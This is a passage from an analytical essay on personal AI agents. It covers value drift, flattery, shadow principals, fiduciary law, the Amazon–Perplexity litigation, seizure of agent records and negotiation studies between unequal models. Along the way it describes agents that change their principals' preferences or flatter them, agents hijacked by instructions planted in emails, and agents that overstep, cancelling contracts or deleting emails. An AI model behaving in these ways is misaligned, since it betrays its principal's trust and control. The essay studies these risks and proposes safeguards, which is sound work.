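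Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the replies outweighed the flattery, and answers did improve on questions with a correct solution. If they are right, most of the change came from new information, the most innocent of the four explanations for the fruit picker's loan. Their participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. But in one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people chose the flattering AI over a neutral and a challenging one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. People may want facts about an investment and sympathy about a quarrel with their sister. If so, flattery will be most tempting in the conversations where a personal agent learns the most about its principal.

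### Possible safeguards

An agent could ask the person to endorse a change in advance. Before it suggested any videos, it could tell the hiker that he would probably come to prefer them and ask whether he minded. This works when the agent can foresee the change and explain it fairly, but less well when people misjudge who they will become. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He would gladly let his agent push him into it, but once he was a poet he would hate it.

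The agent could ask the person about their values again later, but its own influence may have shaped the new answer. In the experiment by Yun and colleagues, one man changed his account of his own values after reading a model's explanation of them. It would help if a different system or a friend asked the question.

People could also set limits for their later selves. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant obeys, the original instruction has no effect, but if it always refuses, Alice is bound by a preference she no longer holds. The 24-hour wait is easier to defend because the gambler can cancel it the next day. A limit could last longer if it had an expiry date, and Alice could choose in advance how much notice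 she must give to end it, perhaps a day for a limit on takeaways and a month for one on her pension.

Another safeguard would cap how fast the agent's model of the person can change. Suppose the agent may raise its score for a Saturday of videos by at most one point a week. The score then takes nine Saturdays to climb from 1 to 9, instead of jumping there after one. Over ten Saturdays, videos now total 54 and hiking 60, so the agent has no reason to change him. But the totals are equal at 72 after twelve Saturdays, and after that videos lead. The cap protects against sudden mistakes, such as an agent overhauling its model of someone after one bad weekend. It also reduces what an agent gains from influencing the person in the short term, but it doesn't deter an agent that plans over a longer period.

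A cap also makes the agent slow to adapt to real changes. If the hiker's wife dies and he wants to spend Saturdays with his children, he needs the agent to adjust immediately. A better version would let him override the cap for changes he reports. It would also compare the current model with last year's as well as last week's, to catch small changes that add up in one direction.

The strictest safeguard would let the agent act only in ways that left its principal's preferences to develop as they would have without it. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues work through, an agent can meet this condition only by doing nothing. A tutor or therapist who couldn't change how people see things would also be useless.

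A milder rule allows influence if every self the person could become would be at least as well off as with no agent. In the hiker's case, this still permits only doing nothing. Showing him videos breaks the rule because the hiker would score those Saturdays 1, compared with 4 with no agent. Helping him hike also breaks it because the man who wants videos would score those Saturdays 2, compared with 3 with no agent, even though that man will never exist unless the agent creates him.

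Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no perfect standard, but note that people without one still help friends whose values are changing, and usually do so acceptably. For an agent, a reasonable minimum would be that its developers don't reward it for satisfaction it produces by changing the person. The agent could also ask its principal before influencing them in any way it can foresee, let limits expire, and occasionally show them what they used to want.

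### A man losing his faith

These safeguards are harder to apply when a person would endorse either outcome. Suppose a man who belongs to a strict church begins to have doubts. In January he asks his agent to help him stay by reminding him to pray, arranging lifts to services and filtering out articles that criticise his religion. In October he asks it to help him leave, find a flat and write to his parents.

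If the agent followed his initial preferences, it would refuse the October request and keep bringing him back. His final preferences don't favour either course, because he will probably be glad of his choice whether he stays or leaves. Even asking what he would endorse on reflection may not settle the question. A believer might reflect by praying and talking to his pastor, and he might see his doubts as a temptation. Someone who has left might think the filter distorted his judgement. The gambler's case is easier in this respect, because she regrets her bets every Saturday morning.

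The agent doesn't have to decide which of them is right. In January it can help with prayers and lifts, which he can cancel whenever he likes. The filter needs more care, because it removes information he would need to judge how his views had formed. The agent could run the filter but tell him every month roughly what it has removed, and ask whether he wants to keep using it.

In October the agent should follow his present request. It could first remind him, once, of what he said in January and why, and check whether something temporary, such as an argument with the pastor, explains the change. It could help him find a flat straight away and suggest that he wait a few days before sending the letter. But if it kept raising the January request after he had answered, it would be pressuring him.

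The most likely failure is that the agent agrees with whatever he feels that day. On a Sunday when he feels sure of his faith, it tells him that his faith is the best thing about him, and on a Wednesday when he feels lonely, it tells him that he has outgrown it. Each reply matches his preferences at the time, but together they could make his doubts and his guilt worse. The agent would serve him better if it remembered both conversations and brought up what he said in one mood when he was in the other.

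### Slow drift over a lifetime

In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen argues that the builders of a personal agent only have to keep value drift "slow and subtle enough to not matter too much within a single human lifetime", rather than solve it in general. If the agent is unsure what is good, it can ask its principal. Branwen accepts that this leaves the long-term alignment problem unsolved.

The argument is strong when the agent drifts and the person doesn't. If the agent starts to treat the electrician as someone who likes new taxes, his answers to its questions will soon correct it. But if the agent slowly changes the electrician, his answers will agree with it at every check. The two could stay in complete agreement for forty years and end up with values he would once have hated. The slow pace makes this harder to notice because he would never see a change large enough to question. He would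 need to compare himself with an old record to detect it, and even then he might attribute the difference to growing up.

Nobody knows how fast such drift would be. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that controlled studies of people using AI typically last only weeks. They measure things such as whom people ask for advice. It would be a mistake to assume that the effects they find would keep growing at the same rate for fifty years, because an effect can appear in the first few days and then level off.

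Even if Branwen is right about one lifetime, his claim doesn't extend to several. If agents moved people's values by a tenth of a point a year on a 100-point scale, someone who lived to 80 would move 8 points, which might not matter much to them. If each generation started where the last one finished and the drift kept the same direction, values would move 50 points in 500 years, and nobody would have lived through more than a small part of the change. If each lifetime's drift went in a random direction instead, much of it would cancel out, and after 500 years values would typically be about 20 points from where they started. Drift in a shared direction is plausible if most agents come from a few base models with similar leanings.

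Values have always changed between generations, and few people would want to return to those of 1526, so a large change is not bad in itself. But people should be able to see what is changing their values and argue about it, whether the influence comes from their own agent or the surrounding culture. Giving each child a new agent would stop one agent's errors from passing directly to the next, but it wouldn't help much if the child had grown up talking to an agent every day. A six-year-old has no settled values for the agent to preserve and can't give informed consent to the ones it encourages, so someone else has to choose what influence the agent may have.

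## Keeping the agent loyal to its person

An agent with an accurate picture of what its principal wants can still act for somebody else. Its maker may earn money by influencing her choices, a stranger may give it instructions, it may exceed its authority while trying to finish a job, or a government may seize or command it. Each problem needs its own safeguard, and some of these safeguards conflict.

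### Shadow principals

A shadow principal is a party other than the user, such as a developer, platform or advertiser, whose interests the agent also serves. If the fruit picker's agent steers her to a bank that pays the agent's maker a referral fee, the maker is a shadow principal. The agent can steer her without lying, by listing that bank first or leaving out a cheaper lender, and she would have to repeat the whole search herself to notice.

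Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect "platform agents" to be the norm unless someone intervenes. They compare intermediaries by whether each represents one side or goes between two, whose interests it advances, and how much it controls what the two sides can do. A lawyer represents one client and advances their interests. A platform such as Amazon goes between buyers and sellers, advances its own interests and sets the terms on which they deal. A platform agent would act as Amazon does, although it might feel more like a lawyer to its user.

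Platform companies already have the users, the data and the money to buy smaller rivals, and AI companies such as OpenAI and xAI want to become platforms too. An agent would also give the company that owns it a new kind of influence. Today's recommender systems work from statistical patterns across billions of people, and most people ignore most advertisements. An agent that had handled someone's messages, shopping and worries for years could tailor the timing and wording of its suggestions to that person. The person would find it hard to leave, because a rival's agent would start with no information about them.

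It is less clear how often deployed agents already favour their makers. Much of the evidence Kapoor and colleagues cite is about older products, such as online shops that promote their own goods. When Fulay and colleagues tested models as trustees voting on other people's behalf, the votes shifted towards the models' own opinions, but that bias didn't obviously benefit the companies that built them.

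Two Californians have made a more specific accusation against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has a built-in agent. In a lawsuit filed on 27 November 2026, they allege that Comet kept sending Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history (IBTimes UK, *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*, 2026). Page addresses can reveal a good deal because they can include search terms. No court has ruled on the suit. If true, the allegation would show that Perplexity collected data against its users' wishes, but not that its agent gave them worse advice.

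### Duties of loyalty and care

In English and American law, a human agent who acts for another person, the principal, is usually a fiduciary with duties of loyalty and care. The duty of loyalty forbids the agent to take secret commissions, work for the other side or exploit confidential information, unless the principal knows the facts and agrees. An agent who takes a secret commission may have to hand it over even if the principal lost nothing. The duty of care requires reasonable skill and effort.

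That last rule would help the fruit picker. She could probably never prove that another bank would have treated her better, but under a duty of loyalty she wouldn't need to. The maker would have to tell her about the referral fee and get her consent, or give up the money. The duty of care would cover other failures, such as an agent misreading the interest rate because its maker had never tested it on loan contracts.

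The law would need several changes before these duties could work for AI. Software has no money to pay damages, so a statute would have to place the duties on the company that provides the agent. It would also have to stop the company from treating a clause buried in its terms of service as the customer's consent. Conflicts of interest would need new rules too. A solicitor can decline to act for both the landlord and the tenant, but a company with 100 million users will constantly have customers on both sides of a deal. It would have to keep each customer's information from the other's agent, and prove that it had done so.

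Disloyalty would also leave less evidence. A dishonest employee may leave emails or confess, but a bias in a trained model may appear only as a pattern across many cases. A regulator could look for it by sending an agent the same 1,000 loan requests before and after its maker signed a deal with a bank. If the agent ranked that bank first 40% of the time before the deal and 60% after, and no lender had changed its terms, the regulator would have reason to ask the maker for an explanation.

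Kapoor and colleagues suggest that agents could carry digital credentials, including one certifying that the agent has a fiduciary duty to its principal. Websites and other agents could check this credential before dealing with the agent. But the credential is only as reliable as the tests used to grant it, and they concede that the technical problem of ensuring an agent's loyalty is "far from solved". A fiduciary law would at least make the company pay for some of the failures.

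### Agents independent of platforms

Kapoor and colleagues prefer agents whose makers have less reason to be disloyal, which they call agent advocates. An agent advocate would act only for its user and run on her own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. It could combine her feeds from several social networks, set up a group chat across different messaging services, or read a website for her and leave out the advertising and tracking. If buyers and sellers each had an agent advocate, the platform between them would have less power to set the terms.

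The proposal depends on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public so that anyone can run and modify them. A small company that built its agents on a closed model would be at the mercy of the model's owner. But many leading open models come from platform companies, whose licences could forbid products that take revenue from their platforms. Chinese developers also have to follow their government's rules. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want democratic governments to fund public models and affordable computing power. They also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, much as net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking websites.

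Users would also need some protection from each other's agents, which might collude or cheat. Kapoor and colleagues propose digital clearinghouses, modelled on the systems that handle online payments, to check transactions and provide a remedy when something goes wrong. They don't expect clearinghouses to become the new platforms, because each would do a single job. But that may not prevent it, since Amazon sold only books before it grew into a platform.

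A bigger difficulty is that makers of agent advocates also need money. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a company could start with a loyal agent and make it less loyal later. If ten million people had confided in that agent, advertisers and larger rivals would have strong reason to make the company an offer. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen proposes to resist this pressure by selling subscriptions, raising little outside money and giving the founders shares with extra votes. This would protect users from impatient investors but leave them more dependent on the founders, who include Branwen.

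The ability to leave may protect users better than any promise about who owns the company. Kapoor and colleagues want data portability rules to cover agents from the start. Branwen's design would make portability easier because it keeps everything the agent learns in a log that the system can add to but never rewrite. A new model can train on that log at any time. If the fruit picker owned her log, she could take it to another company and have a replacement that knew her within days. She would have to start again if the maker kept the log, and the maker would know she had that reason to stay.

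### The right to act through an agent

Even a perfectly loyal agent can't help its person on websites that refuse to deal with it. Someone with an account at an online shop may search, compare and buy by hand, but it is legally unclear whether she may have software do this for her. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, call this uncertainty the delegation gap. Data portability doesn't resolve it, because it only lets her take her data elsewhere. Nor do the official interfaces that platforms offer to developers, because the platforms decide who can use them and how.

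Zhang and Xu propose a delegation right, which would let an account holder authorise an automated proxy to use privileges she already has. The proxy would act in her name and within limits she set, and she could dismiss it at any time. It would gain no right to copy the platform's database, get around its security or do anything else she couldn't do herself.

The argument for a protected right of access rests on what economists call hold-up. Suppose a company could spend £6 million making its agent work well with one large shop, which would create £10 million of value. Once the company has spent the money, the shop can threaten to block the agent unless the company hands over half of that value. The company would be left with £5 million, a loss of £1 million, so if it foresees the threat, it won't invest. The right would remove the threat by preventing the shop from blocking the agent.

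But an unconditional right would create a different problem, because an agent's mistakes can harm people other than its maker. A badly designed shopping agent can overload a website or make fraud harder to detect. An agent in a messaging account also reads messages from people who never agreed to that. Zhang and Xu therefore favour certified delegation, under which a platform would have to admit any agent that met set standards for authorisation, security, record-keeping and data handling, but could refuse the rest. In their simulations this did better than giving either side full control, but they chose the parameters for illustration and don't present the results as estimates of any real dispute. Much would also depend on who ran the certification, since platforms could regain their veto if they wrote the tests.

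The main legal test so far is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, filed in November 2025. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders, and Amazon alleged that Perplexity had disguised it as a human shopper. On 9 March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out that order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls this the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

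The court reasoned that federal hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the decision covers only what "access" means in this law and on these facts. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions in other ways.

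The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December a judge dismissed parts of that complaint but let the claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. The August ruling had relied on the fact that Comet runs on the shopper's own machine, so it might not cover an assistant that works differently.

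Perplexity's victory in August gives users less than a delegation right would. The decision doesn't oblige Amazon to let any agent in, and Amazon can still ban agents in its terms of service. In September it blocked Muse, an assistant made by Meta, and told shoppers that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to. If the shopper is the one who accesses the site, Amazon might also have a claim against her. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves users.

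Access wouldn't make an agent loyal either. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Legally, the shopper is using Amazon, but Perplexity's servers choose the next click. The dispute over Muse is similarly ambiguous. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, seems to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of its shop. Meta says that Muse can't see passwords. Some of Amazon's concerns may be genuine, but both companies would like to decide which products a shopper sees first.

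### Instructions from strangers

A personal agent has to read emails, web pages and documents written by people it doesn't serve. A language model receives this material as text, in the same form as its principal's requests, so it may treat a sentence in a stranger's email as an order. Computer scientists call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for someone who has none. The agent might send private files to a stranger even though its maker and its principal both wanted it to keep the files safe.

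Developers can train a model to resist attacks they know about, but new ones keep appearing. Branwen judges that the field was little closer to a general solution in 2026 than in 2021, and Kapoor and colleagues expected in 2025 that people would keep getting around models' protections. The usual safeguard is to give the agent less power. The part that reads incoming messages might be unable to spend money, and large payments might need approval on the principal's phone, through a channel that no outside message can reach.

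*Guardian Angels* offers a different defence. A general-purpose assistant has to do almost anything for almost anyone, so some user might legitimately give it nearly any instruction. Branwen's digital twin would have one fixed principal and learn what he is like. If he has no reason to email his passwords abroad, a message telling the twin to do so would not fit what it has learned about him, and it would read the message without obeying it. Because the twin keeps learning, its principal could also correct a mistake permanently, whereas an attack that works on a frozen model can work again.

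This is plausible for requests that are clearly out of character. It could also make large-scale attacks harder, since an instruction that fooled one person's twin might look absurd to another's. But attackers would adapt by sending instructions that the principal would find reasonable, as human fraudsters already do. Fixing the principal settles whose wishes count, but not whether a request that is supposed to serve those wishes is honest.

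Branwen's own worry about scams makes the difficulty worse. If he can't recognise them in a few years, a faithful copy of him would have the same weakness. It might still do better than he would, because it could check every message patiently at any hour, but the improvement would come from its greater effort and skill, not its resemblance to him. Continued learning adds another risk, because a false claim the twin trains on may still affect it after its principal has deleted the message containing the claim.

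Branwen introduces the idea with "I speculate" and reports no test of it. Even a large improvement might not be enough for an agent that acts alone. An agent that received 20 planted instructions a day and followed one in 100 would be fooled about every five days. If a fixed principal made it ten times harder to fool, it would still be fooled about every 50 days, and one mistake could empty a bank account. A fixed principal is therefore worth testing as an addition to limited permissions, but relying on it in their place would be reckless.

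### Exceeding its authority

An agent can also overstep without any outside influence. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for finishing tasks, and a forbidden shortcut may be the easiest way to finish. An agent told to find the electrician a cheaper energy tariff might cancel his old contract before he has approved the new one. He could then have to pay an exit fee, even though the agent was trying to help him.

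An agent may also lose a limit it was given. In Branwen's example, an agent deletes emails after its conversation is shortened and the order to keep them is lost. Branwen claims in *Guardian Angels* that current models regularly cheat on tasks or betray their users, even when they are only editing files on a PC. He gives no figures, so readers can infer little about how often the agents people use exceed their instructions.

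The electrician could restrict his agent much as an employer restricts a new bookkeeper. He could give it access to his energy account but not his pension, cap its spending and require his approval for anything he can't reverse. These limits should be in the bank's or the energy company's system as well as in the agent's instructions, because an agent can misread or ignore an instruction but can't spend money that the bank won't release. The conditions that Zhang and Xu attach to delegation rights would also help, because a record of every action would let him see what went wrong and he could withdraw the agent's access at once.

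If tight limits force the agent to ask before every contract, the electrician is back to approving steps one at a time, which leads to inattention. He could start with narrow permissions and widen them as the agent's record grew, but a clean record on small purchases is weak evidence of how it will handle a pension.

### Seizure and compulsion

A personal agent would be a very valuable source of information for police and security services. It would have information about its principal's friends, debts, health and political opinions, and might be able to predict what she would do next. A government could demand her records from the company that hosts the agent, or order the company to secretly change the agent's behavior.

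*Guardian Angels* discusses the first danger in the United States, where information that people give to a company generally loses its constitutional protection against searches. Branwen's claim that this third-party doctrine "destroys all privacy rights" goes too far, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location. But the protection is patchy, and it is unclear how courts would treat a personal agent's records.

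People could keep their agents at home, where the police would normally need a warrant to search. Branwen doubts that many would want to. A home machine is exposed to thieves, relatives, power cuts and slow connections, and most people don't want to maintain a server. He prefers dedicated machines in a data centre, with encryption and attested hardware, which can prove to a distant user what software it is running. In outline, attestation works like this:

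1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software would produce a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint with its secret key and sends it to the user's phone.
4. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the user has approved.
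5. If they match, the phone sends the key that unlocks her data, and the server decrypts it only inside the chip's protected memory.

The hosting company stores files that it can't read, so an order to hand them over achieves little. A secretly altered agent would have the wrong fingerprint, so the user's phone would not unlock her data for it. If the maker also published the fingerprint of each version, she could check that she had the same software as everyone else.

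The method still requires her to trust the chip's manufacturer, which a government might also compel or infiltrate. Attestation proves which program is running, but an unaltered program can still favour its maker. The method won't help if a court orders her to unlock the agent herself, or if the government bans agents it can't inspect. Because she holds her own key, she could also lose it, along with everything the agent had learned in forty years. She could leave a spare with her sister, but then her sister could be robbed or summoned to court.

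Technical protection would therefore work best alongside legal protection. Courts generally can't force a lawyer to reveal what a client said in confidence when asking for advice. Legislators could give a similar privilege to conversations with a personal agent, and Branwen hopes privacy law will catch up once such agents are common. But the privilege would depend on courts to enforce it, so it would help least in the countries where people most need protection.

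### What an agent should refuse its principal

The better these protections work, the more it matters what the principal can make the agent do. Human agents have never owed unlimited loyalty. A solicitor, for example, must keep a client's secrets and argue the client's case, but may not forge a document. Kapoor and colleagues accept that agent advocates could embolden people who want to commit fraud or harass someone. They suggest credentials that trace an agent's actions to an accountable person or company, and defensive agents that detect and stop harmful ones.

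Branwen gives the developer a much smaller role. He writes that a guardian angel (GA) must be able to be as rude or heretical as the person it represents, and that "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem". This is persuasive for private thoughts and drafts. If a man wants an obscene poem about his boss, nobody is harmed when he reads it at home. It is much less persuasive if he tells the agent to post the poem under 500 false names, because the posts would affect his boss. The limits of loyalty should depend more on what the agent does to other people than on whether its words are offensive.

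On that basis, an agent should refuse to help its principal attack people, steal from them, break into their systems or deceive them in ways that would count as fraud. In a rent negotiation, the tenant's agent could keep quiet about the most she can pay, but it couldn't fake a payslip. The agent should also be careful with what other people have told her in confidence. These limits still allow a lot of unkind behaviour. A landlord's agent would serve a lawful eviction notice on a family just before Christmas. If the agent refused, its developer would be making housing policy for everyone who used it.

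An agent can refuse a request without reporting it to the authorities. If it informed the police whenever it suspected a crime, it would have the state as a shadow principal, and people would stop confiding in it, so it would know them less well and represent them worse. There is a case for an exception when someone's life is in immediate danger, as there is for doctors and therapists in many places. Otherwise the agent should only refuse, and do so openly, so that its principal knows it has refused. If it pretended to cooperate and deliberately did the job badly, she couldn't tell whether it was refusing, malfunctioning or being disloyal.

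Whoever sets these limits will have a conflict of interest. Developers can build the limits into the model, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that the same techniques let a company enforce its own rules, legitimate or not, on users before they act. Legislators have a better claim because voters can remove them. However, an agent that refused to do anything illegal would censor its user in a country where criticising the government is a crime. It would be safer for the law to require every agent to follow the same short, public list of refusals, based on serious harm to others, and to give users a way to challenge mistakes.

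Even a good list would be hard to enforce. People can remove an open model's limits if they are able to retrain it, but preventing retraining lets whoever controls the model add limits of their own. Attestation, which lets an agent prove what version it is running, might allow a compromise. A bank could accept payment orders only from agents running a certified version with the required refusals intact, while a user could still run any version she liked for her diary. But whoever wrote the certification standard could then shut an agent out of banking by changing a clause, so a court or another independent body would need the power to overrule them.

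## When some agents are stronger than others

A loyal agent that knows its principal well can still lose to a stronger agent. In the lending example, the bank could use a more capable model than the fruit picker's agent does, run it for longer, or train it specifically to bargain. Researchers have begun to measure how much such gaps disadvantage the weaker side by having AI models negotiate with each other.

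### Project Deal

One of these experiments used people's own belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the company ran in December 2025 among 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals in the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

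Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one was real. After they answered a survey, Anthropic told them that the real one was an all-Opus market, and they met to exchange the goods. The agents in that market had closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The agents had limited information, and one bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Even so, 46% of those asked said they would pay for such a service.

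In the mixed markets, people with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. They also got better prices. For the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets, Anthropic estimates that Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when it sold an item and paid $2.45 less when it bought one. Each difference is more than a fifth of the $12 median price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same person for $65.

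The agents chose whom to trade with, so some of the price difference may come from Opus finding more eager buyers and sellers rather than haggling better. Anthropic acknowledges that its estimates could be too high for this reason. In either case, the person with the weaker agent ends up with less money.

Participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. Anthropic warns that in real markets, people with worse agents might not realise they were losing out.

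The rankings are weak evidence for that warning. A split of 17 to 11 could easily be chance, or it could reflect a real preference for Opus that 28 people are too few to confirm. Participants were also ranking everything they had bought and sold, and someone might sensibly prefer the market where she got the book she wanted to the one that left her $5 richer. The fairness ratings support the warning better, because Anthropic had shown people their results from all four markets before they answered, a comparison nobody can make outside an experiment.

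Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less.

The participants were volunteers from a single AI company, which also made both models. They traded cheap goods with colleagues, using money from their employer. If more had been at stake, people might have checked their deals more carefully and lost less by having a weak agent. But a professional seller would have had more reason to look for an agent's weaknesses. Anthropic says it did little to make the market competitive.

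### Other contests between unequal models

In simulations for *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. When weak models bought from DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest, they paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 paid when it bought from a copy of itself. When they sold to it, they took in 9.5% less on average, and the weakest, GPT-3.5, took in 14% less. These figures come from only 39 cases that every pair of models completed, and they mostly reflect property sales, since the average price was about $1.4 million. If the pattern holds more widely, a weak agent would cost someone more when selling a car than when buying one.

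Weak agents also made outright mistakes. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, agreed to pay more than its budget in nearly 12% of cases, and such mistakes were most common when the budget was low. Some agents with generous budgets told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of personal agents bargaining under pressure, similarly found that in up to 20% of negotiations, depending on the model, agents revealed the price they would automatically accept, and the other side took advantage.

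In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Among the lowest tier of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that would lose money for one side, although agents had instructions to reject such contracts. The rate was 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the best ones. Two older models that don't reason step by step before answering caused nearly all the failures.

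Liang and Xu also paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini and measured how the two sides divided the profit from each deal:

| Seller | Buyer | Buyer's share of the profit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 37.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 41.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | 52.3% |

The better model got a larger share whether it was buying or selling, as in Project Deal. But the gain from upgrading depended on the opponent. A buyer who replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 gained about 10 percentage points against the weaker seller and less than 3 against the stronger one. A better agent might therefore help a shopper much more against a neighbour selling a bike than against a large retailer with a strong agent.

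When models came from different developers, their general ability poorly predicted which would win. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, was about as good as its rivals at finding profitable contracts, but kept only 27% of the profit when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google. Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, tested six models in a simple buying and selling game, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to beat its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet sold well but bought badly. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results, apart from a trend within Google's Gemini series. Someone who bought the most expensive agent, or the one with the best scores on general tests, could still get a poor negotiator.

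Bargaining position mattered more than the choice of model. Liang and Xu told the agents how much delay would hurt each side. Buyers got 71% of the profit when delay hurt the seller much more, and 40% when it hurt the buyer much more. With perfectly rational bargainers, buyers would have got about 91% and 13%. The agents settled closer to an even split, which helped the weaker side.

Other studies have found that models make poor use of their advantages. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models tended to concede more when they had good alternatives and less when they had bad ones. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. Opening offers largely decided the result.

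People with weak bargaining positions can't count on this for long, because developers can train models to bargain harder. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that learned to bargain by being rewarded for good results. When it bought from GPT-5.4, a leading general-purpose model it had never met in training, it scored 0.41 on the paper's measure of success. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 as the buyer. This could help ordinary people, since a specialist model may beat a more powerful general one. But a bank that negotiates the same kind of loan thousands of times a day has more reason to train a specialist than any one borrower does.

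Agents can also differ because the people they represent do. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bargained over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. The results varied at least as much as when people bargained themselves. The participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and better models made little difference.

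That seems to contradict Project Deal, where the model mattered and the bargaining instructions hardly did. The difference may be that the Toyota experiment asked people to write a whole strategy, while Project Deal only asked them to answer an interviewer's questions. If so, a good interview could protect people who are bad at writing instructions. Neither study tested this directly.

### Kulveit's argument

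Before most of these results, Jan Kulveit argued in *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* (June 2025) that people could lose influence even if everyone had an AI representative aligned with them.

Kulveit starts from the premise that companies and states will have agents too. He asks readers to imagine that people hold 60% of the power to shape events, companies 20% and states 20%. Personal agents would increase people's share if companies and states had no agents of their own, but he finds that a strange thing to expect. Walmart, for example, already uses an automated platform to negotiate supplier contracts on a scale that would be impractical for human negotiators, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025). The premise is strong, but on its own it implies only that personal agents would leave the balance of power unchanged.

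The balance would get worse if companies and states bought more computation for their agents. Kulveit expects that every citizen might get some minimum, but that agents whose principals spent more would be far more powerful. The evidence for this is mixed. When Liang and Xu let GPT-5.2 reason for longer, it reached agreements sooner but didn't win a larger share. However, their task, haggling over a quantity and a price, may be too simple for extra reasoning to help much. A company being sued could have thousands of agents search its records and the case law for weaknesses in the claim. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adding agents helped most on harder tasks, although the benefit shrank when the agents were too alike.

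Rich companies can already hire better lawyers than most people can, but Kulveit argues that AI would make things worse. Both sides currently think with human brains, so a company can't hire anyone much cleverer than the best lawyer in the country, and a person suing it might be just as clever. AI would remove that limit, and Kulveit expects that his own hypothetical "o5-mini-cheap" would lose to a "corporate o8-maxed-inference". A company run by AI could also avoid much of the loss that occurs in human organisations when information passes between people and departments. Kulveit bets that it would be easier to upload Google than to upload a person.

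He offers this as a bet, says the matter isn't clear, and wants a theory of how differences in cognitive power affect what each side can achieve. His group tried to study the question with experiments but had to scale them down for lack of funding. Later experiments show that better models often win more, but not that their advantage keeps growing as the gap between models widens.

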